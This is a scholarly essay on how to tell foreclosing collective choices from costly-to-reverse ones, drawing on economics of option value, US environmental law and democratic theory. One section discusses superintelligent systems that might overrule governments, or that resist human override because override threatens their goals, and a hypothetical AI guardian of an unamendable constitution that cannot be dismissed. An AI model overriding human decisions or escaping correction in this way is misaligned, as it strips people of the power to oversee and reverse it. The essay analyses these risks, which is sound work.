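# Telling Foreclosing Collective Choices Apart from Costly-to-Reverse Ones

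## What it means to undo a collective choice

A collective choice is a decision that binds a whole society, or all of humanity, whether people make it by vote, through a government or simply by acting alike in large numbers. Most of these choices are costly to reverse, meaning that people can undo them if they accept the resulting expense, delay, deaths or conflict. A few are foreclosing, meaning that once they take effect, the people who live under them can no longer undo them. Political theorists, lawyers, economists and, more recently, researchers on artificial intelligence have tried to define the difference, and they do not agree.

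Read literally, the word "irreversible" covers everything, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives deliberately trivial examples. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours are gone forever. If someone delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, the oil that would have flowed in those years does not flow then. Read narrowly, the word covers almost nothing, since a legislature can repeal nearly any law it has passed, and people with unlimited time, energy and resources could in principle undo nearly any effect. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, therefore require any usable definition to count some changes as irreversible, but not all.

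Permanence is also a poor guide to importance. *Irreversible Losses* (Spiekermann, 2019) observes that filling in a local pond may be as final as losing the Great Barrier Reef. Yet few people worry about the pond. Sunstein addresses this by separating the value of keeping options open from the loss of unique things. Collective choices require some simpler distinctions first.

### The rule and its consequences

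The most careful vocabulary comes from Andrae's *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017), a German doctoral thesis on whether majority decisions are more rational and more democratic when their consequences have to be reversible. Near the start, Andrae cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's much-quoted line that "the essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively." Andrae comments that this line has content only if a later majority can change the rule and can also undo what the rule has done.

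Revisability, the legal half of undoing a collective choice, is the possibility of repealing or amending a decision. Most legal systems provide it by default, under the maxim that a later law overrides an earlier one. Majority rule depends on revisability because a minority has much more reason to accept defeat if it could rewrite the law once it becomes a majority.

Some rules are exceptions to the default. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when a constitution shields it against later change. North Carolina's constitution of 1776 declared that its bill of rights "ought never to be violated on any pretense whatsoever". The eternity clause of Germany's Basic Law puts certain principles beyond amendment. The prevailing view among German jurists is that the clause also protects itself, so a two-thirds majority cannot delete the clause first and then the principles. Andrae takes another example,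 about treaties, from the jurist Henseler. A state can leave a treaty by its own declaration, but it cannot rejoin that way, because the other parties have a say.

Reversibility concerns whether a choice's consequences can be undone. A parliament that repeals the permit for a quarry does not put the hill back. Wars are Andrae's extreme case, since a government can end a war but cannot bring back the dead. A choice's effects may also fade while the choice itself stands, as when the police stop enforcing a ban that no one is allowed to repeal. Andrae therefore treats revisability as neither necessary nor sufficient for reversibility. The absence of a bar to repeal, which politicians like to offer as reassurance, does not show that repealing a law would reverse any of its effects.

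### Strict and practical irreversibility

Andrae describes consequences in terms of a society's option space, the set of ways it has of dealing with a problem. If a society can drop a policy at no cost, its option space stays whole and may grow over the years as science makes new things possible. Under strict irreversibility, the policy has consequences that no available means would undo at any price, so some options are lost immediately and permanently. Andrae's standard example is nuclear power. A country may enjoy cheaper electricity in the short run and can switch to wind and solar power in the long run, but it will still have to look after radioactive waste for ten thousand years.

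Strict irreversibility has fewer clear examples than one might expect. Andrae hesitates to count even extinction, because biologists often struggle to prove that a species has died out, and later scientists might bring it back under artificial conditions. Andrae does not extend this caution to the waste, but it applies there too, since the burden would stop being permanent if someone found a cheap way to make the waste harmless. Strict irreversibility is always relative to the means available at a given date, so calling a loss strictly irreversible also involves a forecast about technology.

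Practical irreversibility falls between these two cases, and Andrae considers it the more important in practice. All the old options remain possible in principle, but returning to one is so burdensome that a society that would prefer it does not try.

For Andrae, a cost of whatever size is prohibitive only if it deters a whole society that would actually prefer the alternative. Demolishing the Palast der Republik, the former East German parliament building in Berlin, cost more than 100 million euros, but the cost was not prohibitive, because Germany wanted the building gone and paid for it. Andrae reaches the same conclusion about the pyramids of Giza and the palace of Versailles. Monuments are expensive, but a society that wanted to be rid of their consequences could manage it.

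The examples on the other side are mostly institutions. Andrae lists currency reforms, the transition from a planned economy to a market one, and very large construction projects on which much else depends. All of these affect many parts of society at once, and each part then adjusts to the others. Lock-in, the process by which repeated choices make one option beat all its rivals, is one way to reach this state. In the autumn of 2012, the president of the European Central Bank said that the euro was irreversible. Andrae criticizes such statements rather severely, arguing that whoever declares an institution irreversible is in effect announcing, and sometimes wishing, that every later generation will have fewer options.

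The test is useful because it adjusts to the size and wealth of the society, includes costs other than money, and distinguishes between two situations that look identical from outside. A country may keep its currency because it likes it or because it dreads the cost of leaving, and the choice is practically irreversible only in the second case.

Andrae's test also has a weakness, because it relies on knowing what people would prefer if reversal were free, and preferences adapt. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, discusses a proposal to turn the North Sea into a lake by building two dams, one between France and England and one between Scotland and Norway. If the dams ended the main migratory bird routes over north-western Europe, people born later might never realise what pleasure the birds had given, and so would not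 want the dams removed for that reason. Under Andrae's test, the cost of reversal would not count as prohibitive for them, because it would not be stopping anyone from a reversal they wanted. That seems wrong, because the test misses the loss when a choice removes people's wish to undo it.

Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a party. A change is irreversible for a party if its effects will last at least that party's lifetime, if the party has no way of acquiring the means to undo them, and if the change either destroys something the party has reason to regard as irreplaceable or creates something without a functional equivalent. A new law can therefore be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government that passed it. With collective choices, the party is usually the society as a whole, but this leaves open whose means count, because a society includes people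 who lost the vote and, over time, people born after it.

### The same again, or something as good

Undoing a choice can mean restoring the earlier state exactly or reaching one that is just as good. Andrae requires only the second. The example is Stuttgart 21, the rebuilding of Stuttgart's main railway station, which involved a protected historic building. Once such a station is demolished, no one can bring back the original, but builders can put up a faithful copy. Andrae counts this as reversal because the copy is close enough to being equally useful.

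Pols and Romijn would accept a replacement for things people value as a means to something else, but not for things people value for their own sake. If the Eiffel Tower fell and engineers rebuilt it bolt for bolt, many would still feel that the tower was gone. Another large herbivore could fill the Javan rhinoceros's place in the ecosystem, but it would not be a Javan rhinoceros. They also distinguish a substitute from compensation, using another philosopher's example: a loaf of bread may compensate for the loss of a glass of water, but it is not a substitute because no one can drink it. But they do not treat every object as unique, because every demolition would then be irreversible and the definition would fail their own condition.

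The choice of standard therefore often settles whether a loss counts as final before anyone has looked at the case. Most losses are final if undoing them means restoring the identical thing, but most are reversible if something equally useful will do, provided that someone is entitled to judge what is equal. After Franco's death in 1975, for example, Spain got a constitutional monarchy with free elections, not the republic he had overthrown. The republic's defeat was final by the standard of identity, but by the standard of equivalence Spaniards had largely undone it within a few years.

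Under either standard, Doorn considers irreversible consequences less worrying when they open new opportunities or leave room for compensation than when they reduce what later people can do. The North Sea dams would take away some livelihoods and make others possible, and Doorn treats both facts as relevant. On this view, an argument against a change has to show more than that the change is permanent.

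### An AI system that keeps options open

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An option-preserving superintelligence would aim to keep humanity able to change course, whatever course humanity prefers, whereas most proposals for making a superintelligence safe try to give it good goals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that people preserve options too, by delaying decisions about the governance of space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, so that no early decision forces civilisation onto one path.

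Heitzig and Potham (2026) formalise one such aim in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their system estimates how many different goals each person could attain, given how people tend to behave, and tries to keep that number high, giving most weight to those with least power. It is not told what people actually want and does not try to infer it. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. Heitzig and Potham argue that a system with this objective would accept correction from humans and avoid irreversible changes to its surroundings. They support this with proofs and stylised situations, and leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

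A superintelligence strong enough to overrule a government would need to distinguish foreclosing choices from costly ones more than any human institution does. Behr (2019), in *Reversibility*, holds that political action is responsible only if it is reversible. This advice calls for humility from ministers, but it would be alarming as an instruction to a superintelligence, since nearly every serious reform has some effect that no one can take back. If the system treated all such reforms as foreclosing, it would end up ruling on pensions, borders and school closures, and elections would decide very little.

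*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result, in which humanity is managed rather than destroyed and its authority is "intact in form and idle in force". The paper mentions a version that people might build on purpose, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", which would have powers of surveillance and policing to keep humanity safe from itself. But it argues that nobody need intend this result, because other things being equal, people's power to override a system lowers the chance that the system attains its goal. This holds for any goal, even a benevolent one that the designers specified correctly. The goal of preserving people's options seems to be an exception, since the power to override is among the things it protects, but only to the extent that the system understands what changing course involves. If it mistakes a choice that is hard to reverse for a foreclosing one, it will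 overrule people in order to protect their freedom.

Drawing the line too narrowly creates the opposite problem. In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes a humble, cautious and multilateral system that seeks others' approval before acting, moves in small steps, and often refrains from doing what it thinks best. One of the models is a Daoist superintelligence that regards humans as a nature lover regards wild animals, and lets events take their sometimes painful course. Such a system would leave ordinary politics alone, but it might also stand by while a majority voted away something that no later majority could recover.

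### Four test votes

The competing views can be compared using four imagined votes. In each, the vote is lawful, the count is honest, and a clear majority understands what it is voting for. This rules out objections based on fraud or ignorance, so any objection has to be about what the decision does to later choices.

- Vote A: the country dismantles all its nuclear power stations. Crews take the reactors apart, and the waste from past decades stays where it is. Nothing in the decision forbids a later parliament to build new stations.

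- Vote B: the country suspends elections for as long as the government in office thinks fit. The decision names no date, and only the government can say when people will vote again. No physical thing changes.

- Vote C: the country closes the last institutes that keep a certain technical skill alive and destroys their archive. The staff find other work. Later parliaments remain free to found new institutes and to pay for them.

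- Vote D: the country gives an AI system the permanent task of enforcing a constitution that no one may amend. The majority thinks the constitution a good one, and it may be right. Neither parliament nor any later majority has a legal procedure for altering the text or dismissing the system.

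## The view that reversibility is a matter of cost

Economists mostly don't treat irreversible choices as a separate class. They hold that every choice has a reversal cost, which is everything people must give up to undo it at a given time, and that people call a choice irreversible when this cost is very high. Sunstein suggests that reversible and irreversible choices may form "a continuum, not a dichotomy". People can often return developed land to its earlier state if they accept the expense, and they can even restore lost forests. On this view, practical and strict irreversibility are both at the high end of the same scale of reversal costs.

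The economics of investment has a similar scale. An investment is irreversible to the extent that the investor cannot get the money back. An investor can recover all the money in a bank account, none of the money spent on advertising, and part of the money spent on an office computer, which resells for much less than it cost. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* models this with a single parameter for how far an investor can undo an investment.

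If reversibility comes in degrees, caution should too. Sunstein gives marriage as an example. The harder law or custom makes it to divorce, the more reason couples have to work to keep their freedom before they marry. This is true whether or not marriage is "really" irreversible.

### Why waiting has a value of its own

The theory behind this view dates from 1974, when two papers independently reached much the same result. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry counts a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduces the variety of possible choices for a long time. By this definition, a decision can be irreversible without making anything impossible, and "greatly" and "for a long time" are both matters of degree.

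Planners who do not know what the forests will be worth often compare the road with the forests as if the average of the possible values were certain. Henry proved that this shortcut leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest in the first period, they can choose again in the second, when they know more about its value, but if they log it, they have no choice left. Preserving the forest therefore has a benefit that a comparison of expected values leaves out, which is the chance to use what they learn. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Arrow and Fisher say that planners should adjust the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "to reflect the loss of options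 it entails".

This extra benefit is the option value of preserving the forest, meaning the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. Fisher later listed three conditions that must all hold for it to exist: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink over time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. Waiting has no extra value if people already know the costs and benefits, if they would learn nothing more by waiting, or if they can act first and reverse the decision later.

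### A dam and a valley

A small example shows how much the third condition matters. Suppose a government can build a dam that floods a valley. The dam yields 4 in each of two periods. If the valley is still dry in period two, it is worth 14 if the country turns out to need the valley's farmland and 0 if it doesn't, with equal odds. People learn between the periods whether the farmland is needed.

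Suppose first that no one can ever drain the valley once it is flooded. Building now gives 4 + 4 = 8. Never building gives the average of 14 and 0, which is 7. A planner who compares only these two options will build, but waiting is better. If the government waits, it gets nothing in period one. It then keeps the valley if the land proves to be worth 14, and builds if the land proves worthless, which yields 4. The average of 14 and 4 is 9.

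Economists measure the advantage in two ways, and Traeger (2013) explains how they differ in *What's the Option?*. The quasi-option value, from the environmental literature, is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Without learning, someone who waited would do best to keep the valley, for an average of 7, so learning adds 9 − 7 = 2. The option value that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck borrowed from finance is what the chance to wait adds to the best now-or-never choice, here 9 − 8 = 1. By Traeger's rule, the government should build now only if the ordinary advantage of building over renouncing, here 8 − 7 = 1, is larger than the quasi-option value plus whatever a postponed dam would be worth without learning, here 2 + 0 = 2. Since 1 is less than 2, the government should wait.

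Now suppose the government can drain the valley between the periods at a reversal cost of *c*. If it builds now, it gets 4 in period one. If the land then proves worthless, it keeps the dam and gets another 4. If the land proves to be worth 14, it drains the valley and gets 14 − *c*, as long as that exceeds the 4 from keeping the dam. Building now is then worth 4 + ½ × 4 + ½ × (14 − *c*), or 13 − *c*/2.

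| Reversal cost | Building now | Waiting | Better first move | If the land proves to be worth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 9 | Build | People drain the valley |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | Build | People drain the valley |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | Either | People drain the valley |
| 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Wait | People drain the valley |
| 10 or more | 8 | 9 | Wait | The dam stays |

Once the cost *c* rises above 8, the government should wait instead of building. Once it reaches 10, nobody would ever drain the valley, because they would gain nothing by it, and this meets Andrae's definition of practical irreversibility. Between 8 and 10, people would drain the valley if they came to regret the dam, but the government should still be as cautious as if the dam were permanent. One could defend either 8 or 10 as the line between costly and foreclosing choices.

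Each number depends on both the dam and the valley. The 8 is the dam's first-period yield divided by the chance of regret, 4 ÷ ½. The 10 is what people would gain by having the valley back, 14 − 4. If the land might be worth 30, people would pay any cost below 26 to drain it, so a reversal cost of 12 would no longer stop them. If the chance that the land is valuable were only one in four, waiting would be worth 6.5, and the government should build at once even if no one could ever undo the dam.

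The value of building now also changes without a jump. It falls by half a unit for each unit of reversal cost, because people expect to pay that cost half the time, and it stops falling when the cost reaches 10. In this example, building now has the same value whether reversal costs 10 or is impossible.

That last result depends on everyone knowing that the land cannot be worth more than 14. Suppose it unexpectedly turns out to be worth 40. A society that can drain the valley for 12 does so and nets 28, while one that cannot drain it at any price keeps the dam, which is worth 4. It is therefore still worth distinguishing strict irreversibility from prohibitive cost, at least where people may badly misjudge how much they will regret a choice.

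### Paying to keep a choice open

Sunstein turns the theory into a rule for governments, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators face a loss they could not undo, and do not know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes this payment as a premium "to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. Sunstein compares it to an investor's purchase of land containing gold that is currently too expensive to mine. The investor may never dig, but owns the right to do so if the cost falls.

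Judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein discusses, defends early climate policy on the grounds that modest cuts in emissions now would buy the option of slowing global warming later at a lower cost, even though the size of the threat is disputed.

The principle justifies paying a premium but also limits it. In the version of the dam example without reversal, the government should pay up to 1 for the right to wait. Sunstein admits he has no formula for real cases. He also warns that poor countries might bear much of the cost of an option that mainly protects other people's flexibility. Whether a premium is fair is therefore a separate question from whether it is worth paying.

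### Irreversible commitments in American law

Congress was using a related idea before economists had worked it out. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before major actions such as licensing a nuclear power plant. For half a century, the statement had to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" involved. Sunstein finds an implicit understanding of option value here, since officials who cannot tell how large a permanent loss will be should at least know about it before they decide. But the duty is only to disclose, so an agency that has properly described a loss may still cause it.

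Courts have therefore concentrated on timing. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the government had studied the effects of whale hunting by the Makah tribe too late, because it had already signed an agreement to support the hunt. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, had explained in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) that administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly complete project than to drop one that has barely started. A late study may therefore be accurate and still change nothing. Breyer concluded that judges should consider this risk when asked to halt work. On this account, part of the cost of reversing a decision is the psychological resistance of the people who would have to reverse it.

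Congress narrowed the clause in 2023. Agencies must now identify only commitments of "Federal resources", as Spies explains in a commentary on the amendments, and the copy of the statute published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has this wording. The clause now seems not to cover a privately owned forest that a federally licensed project would destroy. The impact statement must still describe foreseeable harm that the agency cannot avoid, but it need not identify separately which of that harm is permanent.

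A much larger change followed on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of how the government permits energy and infrastructure projects. Congress apparently did not set out to change the commitments clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, lists new data standards and changes of terminology for the part of NEPA that contains the clause.

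The act matters more after a project has its permit. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026), an opponent of the bill, analysed its revised text in November in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. On his reading, a court that finds an environmental review inadequate can send it back to the agency but cannot cancel the permit, which stays in force in the meantime. An agency that tried to apply later changes in the law to the project could owe billions of dollars in penalties unless it proved that an exception applied. His earlier memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder 2026), says that the original bill barred preliminary injunctions, the remedy Breyer had defended, for breaches of NEPA.

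If Bookbinder is right about the penalties, Congress has raised the cost of reversal simply by writing them into a statute. A pipeline is no harder to dig up than before, but a later government has to pay more to change its terms. The cost view can account for this, and it implies that today's majority can set part of the price that later majorities would pay to reverse its decisions.

The Endangered Species Act goes beyond disclosure. A federal agency whose project may affect a protected species must consult the government's wildlife experts. During the consultation, section 7(d) bars the agency and any company seeking a permit from making an irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources that would foreclose reasonable alternatives for sparing the species. Congress added this rule in 1978, the year the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a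 small fish.

Section 7(d) closely follows the logic of the two-period argument. It forbids only commitments that remove alternatives, and only while information is still arriving, so an agency may keep spending as long as a harmless alternative remains open. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the revised text that Bookbinder analysed, has a section on timelines for these consultations, and any limit on their length also limits how long the ban on commitments lasts.

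*Conner v. Burford* (1988) concerned when a commitment happens. The government had sold hundreds of oil and gas leases in two Montana national forests without preparing an impact statement, and nobody had drilled yet. Some leases prohibited the holder from occupying the surface without further approval. The appeals court held that selling these committed nothing, because the government could still refuse all drilling, and compared them to a right of first refusal. Under the other leases, the government could regulate drilling but no longer forbid it, so selling them was an irreversible commitment that required an impact statement beforehand.

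The court also refused to let section 7(d) replace a full study. Before the sale, the wildlife experts had to assess both the leases and the drilling likely to follow, rather than one stage at a time.

An economist might find the ruling on the leases slightly odd, because the government could presumably have bought them back, so the sale had a reversal cost like any other. The judges asked whether the government could still say no, rather than how high that cost was. They treated the loss of that power as the commitment, even though no trees had been cut. This test is easier to apply than an estimate of option value, but it is not purely about cost.

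### When waiting is irreversible too

In the dam example, the government lost only one period's yield by waiting, but the loss is often larger. A country that postpones cutting its emissions adds gases to the atmosphere that will stay there for centuries, but cutting them now requires investment in equipment that the country cannot recover. Replacing fossil fuels may also lead to more nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, conceded that irreversible harms may lie on all sides of a problem and that regulation itself may cause them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also notes that a policy's costs may be as irreversible as the loss of the benefits it destroys, and mentions investment in fishing fleets.

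People may also learn nothing by waiting. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier assumes that the missing information about genetically modified organisms can be obtained only by releasing them. In such cases the argument for waiting can disappear.

Both problems show up in the dam example. If the government loses its chance to build unless it builds now, waiting is worth only 7, the same as renouncing, so building, which is worth 8, is better even though no one can undo it. The result is the same if people can discover what the land is worth only by flooding it.

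Defenders of the cost view reply that planners should count reversal costs on both sides, which is easy to do arithmetically. This reply works and, if anything, helps their case, because when both alternatives are irreversible, planners can choose between them only by comparing the sizes of the reversal costs. But the precautionary principle then loses much of its appeal, because it no longer gives planners a reason to leave things as they are. Fisher found that the theory in the abstract could not settle whether uncertainty about the climate was a reason to invest sooner or later. Sunstein agrees that everything depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, but regulators lacked those figures when they turned to the principle.

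### Who is left to set the price

A different objection concerns the price itself. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, critics whom Sunstein quotes, write that it "is hard to imagine a price for an irreversible loss". Sunstein answers that people set such prices regularly, at least for the risk of a loss. Many would pay to preserve a remote island that they will never visit, and American courts require agencies to count this kind of value when they assess damage to natural resources. (Sunstein's separate argument, that some losses are unlike money in kind, belongs to a different view.)

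This is a good answer for losses that have not happened yet, but after a loss, the people living with it have to judge whether reversing it is worth the cost. They may not know what they lost, like the people in Doorn's example who grow up without the migratory birds, or they may not be free to act on what they know.

The dam example avoided this difficulty because everyone could learn what the land was worth and act on it. Suppose instead that whoever builds the dam also gains control of the land surveys and the courts. After building, there is only a probability *q* that people can find out the land's value and are free to drain the valley. If the government waits, they keep both abilities. For a reversal cost *c* below 10, building now is worth 8 + *q* × (5 − *c*/2). Even if draining the valley cost nothing, this would be 8 + 5*q*, which beats waiting only when *q* is above one in five.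 So a choice can call for great caution even when undoing it would be free.

An economist can reply, correctly in a formal sense, that this is still accounting, because the calculation includes the loss of knowledge or freedom as a probability and could also include it as the cost of regaining them. But the result now depends on whether people will be able to act rather than on what acting would cost them, and the theory of investment gives little help in estimating that. Someone who buys land with gold in it is the same investor afterwards, with the same right to dig or not to dig. A society, however, may come out of a collective choice with less power to make the next one, a loss that has no market price.

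### The four votes, priced

The cost view fits Vote A, the dismantling of the nuclear power stations, best. New stations would take many years and a lot of money, but engineers know how to build them and can estimate the cost, so the vote is only costly to reverse. Keeping the reactors would also have permanent effects, since they would go on producing waste. An economist might suggest a cheaper compromise: switching the reactors off but delaying their dismantling until the price of other energy is clearer.

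This view also treats Vote C, which closes the last institutes for a technical skill and destroys their archive, as a practical question. Rediscovering the skill could cost more than any later parliament would pay, while copying the archive and employing a few specialists would cost very little. Whether the loss is practically irreversible depends on how badly the country turns out to need the skill, which nobody knows at the time of the vote. That uncertainty is the reason to pay to keep the skill recoverable. The country can still close the institutes if it keeps the archive and pays the specialists to train successors.

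The cost of reversing Vote B, the suspension of elections, depends on who is trying to reverse it. The government can do so at almost no cost by announcing a date, while voters may have to mount an uprising. Both costs are legitimate measures, but an analyst has to decide whose to count before placing the vote on the scale. If the analyst counts only money and materials, Vote B comes out as the cheapest of the four decisions to undo.

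Vote D, the permanent AI guardian of an unamendable constitution, is at the far end of the same scale. Undoing it would mean defeating the system, which people may be unable to do. Sunstein's framework offers an argument for voting yes, which he calls precommitment value. Societies sometimes want less flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and a constitution can protect them against their own later weakness. But a yes vote would also give up the option value of everything that people might learn about their constitution for as long as the system lasts, and most economists would probably advise the country to vote no. They would have to base that advice on a judgement about how large the gains and losses are, however, and a majority that expected enough from the constitution could accept every step of their reasoning and still vote yes.

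## The view that the line is the loss of the means to reconsider

Many democratic theorists would oppose Vote D however good the constitution was. They hold that a choice is foreclosing when it takes away a society's ability to choose again, even if its other effects would be easy to undo. Even a one-line decree can be foreclosing if it leaves nobody able to repeal it. A very expensive dam is only costly to reverse, because people who regret building it can still argue, vote and have it removed.

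Przeworski wrote in 1991 that in a democracy nothing is decided definitively, which sums up a much older idea. *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (Przeworski 2024) states it more exactly, saying that a regime is democratic if and only if people are free to choose governments and to remove them. While they have that freedom, whatever the voters decide is democratic, even if it is repulsive. Losers can wait for the next election because their defeats are temporary. Many Americans thought the 2000 election was a disaster, but they knew there would be another election in 2004. When that one went even worse for them, they could still hope for 2008, when Barack Obama was elected.

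### Why the losers obey

Majority voting is also used outside democracies, including by cardinals and the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party, as Hofmann and Dreier note in *Repräsentation, Mehrheitsprinzip und Minderheitenschutz* (1989). They examine five kinds of justification for it, including the claims that majorities are more often right and that majority rule leaves more people free, and conclude that all five are merely pragmatic. People who lost a vote and still think the result wrong therefore need some further reason to accept it. Scheuner's *Das Mehrheitsprinzip in der Demokratie* (1973) offers one by arguing that a majority decision can bind the minority only if the minority can expect to govern in the future.

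The jurist Hans Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's constitution of 1920, derived a similar condition from majority rule. Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument in *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*. Suppose a decision is legitimate only while a majority supports it. Support can change, so people must be able to find out whether the decision still has it. For that they need free votes, an opposition that can challenge the decision, and the power to revoke it. Kelsen concluded that majority rule is incompatible with any dictatorship, including one that a majority has set up and still supports.

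Lagerspetz adds an arithmetical argument for making democracy unalterable. Five people vote yes or no, and all 32 combinations of votes are equally likely. Under simple majority rule, each person gets the result they want in 22 of the 32 cases. That falls to 20 if a proposal needs four votes, 17 if it needs all five, and 16 if one of the others decides alone. People who don't know which side they will be on should therefore prefer majority rule and a constitution that never lets anyone replace it with a worse rule.

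The ranking is correct, but the margin is large only because the group is small. With a million voters and the same assumptions, the chance of being on the winning side is about 50.04 per cent, against 50 per cent under a dictator. Majority rule does better when more people agree. If 60 per cent of people agree on a question, majority rule satisfies 60 per cent, while a dictator picked at random satisfies 52 per cent on average.

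### The German debate of the 1980s

In November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment of new American nuclear missiles, despite enormous demonstrations. Protesters had also spent years trying to stop the construction of nuclear power stations. The government could answer both movements by pointing to its majority.

In the essay collection *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie*, Guggenberger and Offe (1984) challenged that answer. They argued that majority rule binds the losers only while they can later win and undo the result, and that a majority may prevent this by building reactors or stationing missiles. Andrae quotes Offe on radioactive waste and notes that Offe thought military and armaments decisions were similar. A later majority cannot remove the waste by voting, and there may be no later majority after a nuclear war.

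Chaloupek (2004) reports in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, a review of Offe's essays, that Offe also held that majorities can decide legitimately only within a secure structure that they may not vote on. Offe saw a danger in political elites who use power they once won by majority to make their position permanent. His remedies included more federal decision-making and stronger proportional representation. He also proposed letting people decide when to hold a vote and whether a question should go to a vote at all, which Chaloupek finds vague and unconvincing. That criticism seems fair, because a minority that could take nuclear power off the ballot would also be imposing its preference on everyone else.

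Germans have since got rid of both the missiles and the reactors. The missiles left under a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, so the losers of 1983 cannot take much of the credit. The opponents of nuclear power, however, won elections and changed the law, as losers are supposed to be able to do, and the last reactors closed in 2023. The waste remains, but it did not stop them from winning. Guggenberger and Offe had treated the permanence of a decision's effects and the loss of the power to decide as one problem, but this case shows that a decision can have permanent effects without taking away the power to change course.

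### What a society needs in order to change its mind

The means to reconsider have at least five parts. One is a legal route to change, which treaties can narrow. In 2015 Germany's Constitutional Court held that parliament must always be able to pass a law that conflicts with a treaty approved by an earlier parliament. Hohnerlein (2020), in *Recht und demokratische Reversibilität*, notes that the court expressly invoked democratic reversibility. But the ruling preserves this route only within German law, because Germany still owes the other parties what it promised them.

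An earlier law can also make the route more expensive. In 2016 the court allowed, in principle, the faster nuclear phase-out that parliament had adopted after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. But it objected that parliament had offered the companies no compensation for much of the electricity that a 2002 law had still permitted them to generate.

A legal route is of little use if nobody can replace the people who control it. The philosopher Karl Popper therefore distinguished governments that people can remove without bloodshed from those they can't. Rulers can become impossible to remove even while elections continue. Hofmann and Dreier mention countries that gave up majority voting systems because no change of government would otherwise have been possible. Northern Ireland's government abolished proportional representation for parliamentary elections in 1929, and the Unionist Party won every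 election until Britain suspended the parliament in 1972. The party would probably have won most of those elections under proportional representation too.

People also need free information and an organised opposition. They have to learn what a choice has done and how many others regret it. If everyone who regrets a decision believes they are nearly alone, nobody campaigns for repeal, and a government can lose majority support without anyone knowing.

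Even a successful campaign achieves nothing unless soldiers, police, judges and tax collectors obey the new decision. In Myanmar's 1990 election, the opposition won about four-fifths of the seats, but the army kept power. The voters had no way to make officials act on the result.

Finally, a new government needs the means to carry out its decisions, such as money, staff and control of its territory. Its predecessor may have deliberately reduced them. Andrae cites a 1989 economic analysis by Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson of how governments restrict their successors. In their model, a conservative government that expects to lose to a party with more expensive plans may borrow heavily so that its successor has less to spend. Persson and Svensson mention Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments as examples of such restrictions.

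This view has to limit what counts as material capacity. Every expensive reversal strains some resource, so without a limit the view would become the same as the cost view. A reasonable limit is to count only what a society needs to carry out decisions in general, which would include the power to raise taxes but not a particular factory.

In the dam example, *q* was the chance that people could find out the land's value and were free to act on it. If each of the five parts has a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. In practice, failures are rarely independent. A government that has captured the courts will find it easier to close newspapers. Przeworski describes how the opposition becomes unable to win elections, or to take office if it does win, while other institutions can no longer control the executive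 and the authorities suppress protest by force.

### Rules that no one may repeal

Entrenchment closes the legal route to reconsidering a choice, but how firmly depends on the wording. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Suber distinguishes clauses that protect other rules from clauses that protect themselves. Under the United States Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but nothing in the text protects this provision from repeal. Perhaps the other states could repeal it by the ordinary amendment procedure and then take away the unwilling state's equal vote with a second amendment. If so, the protection only adds a step. Suber sees arguments on both sides, and notes that it is tempting to read such clauses as implicitly protecting themselves, since they would otherwise be less useful.

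Germany's eternity clause, Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, rules out this two-step method on the prevailing reading. The clause puts human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states, among other things, beyond amendment. If foreclosing simply means losing the ability to choose again, such a clause would be objectionable, yet many supporters of democracy think it protects later choice.

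In a well-known 1988 defence of binding rules, the political theorist Stephen Holmes compared constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts speakers but also enables them to say things. He argued that a people cannot form a common decision without settled procedures, so a generation that inherits regular elections is freer than one that has to invent them. Holmes was arguing against a strong tradition. Andrae quotes his observation that the ban on binding future generations had numerous theoretical supporters by the end of the eighteenth century.

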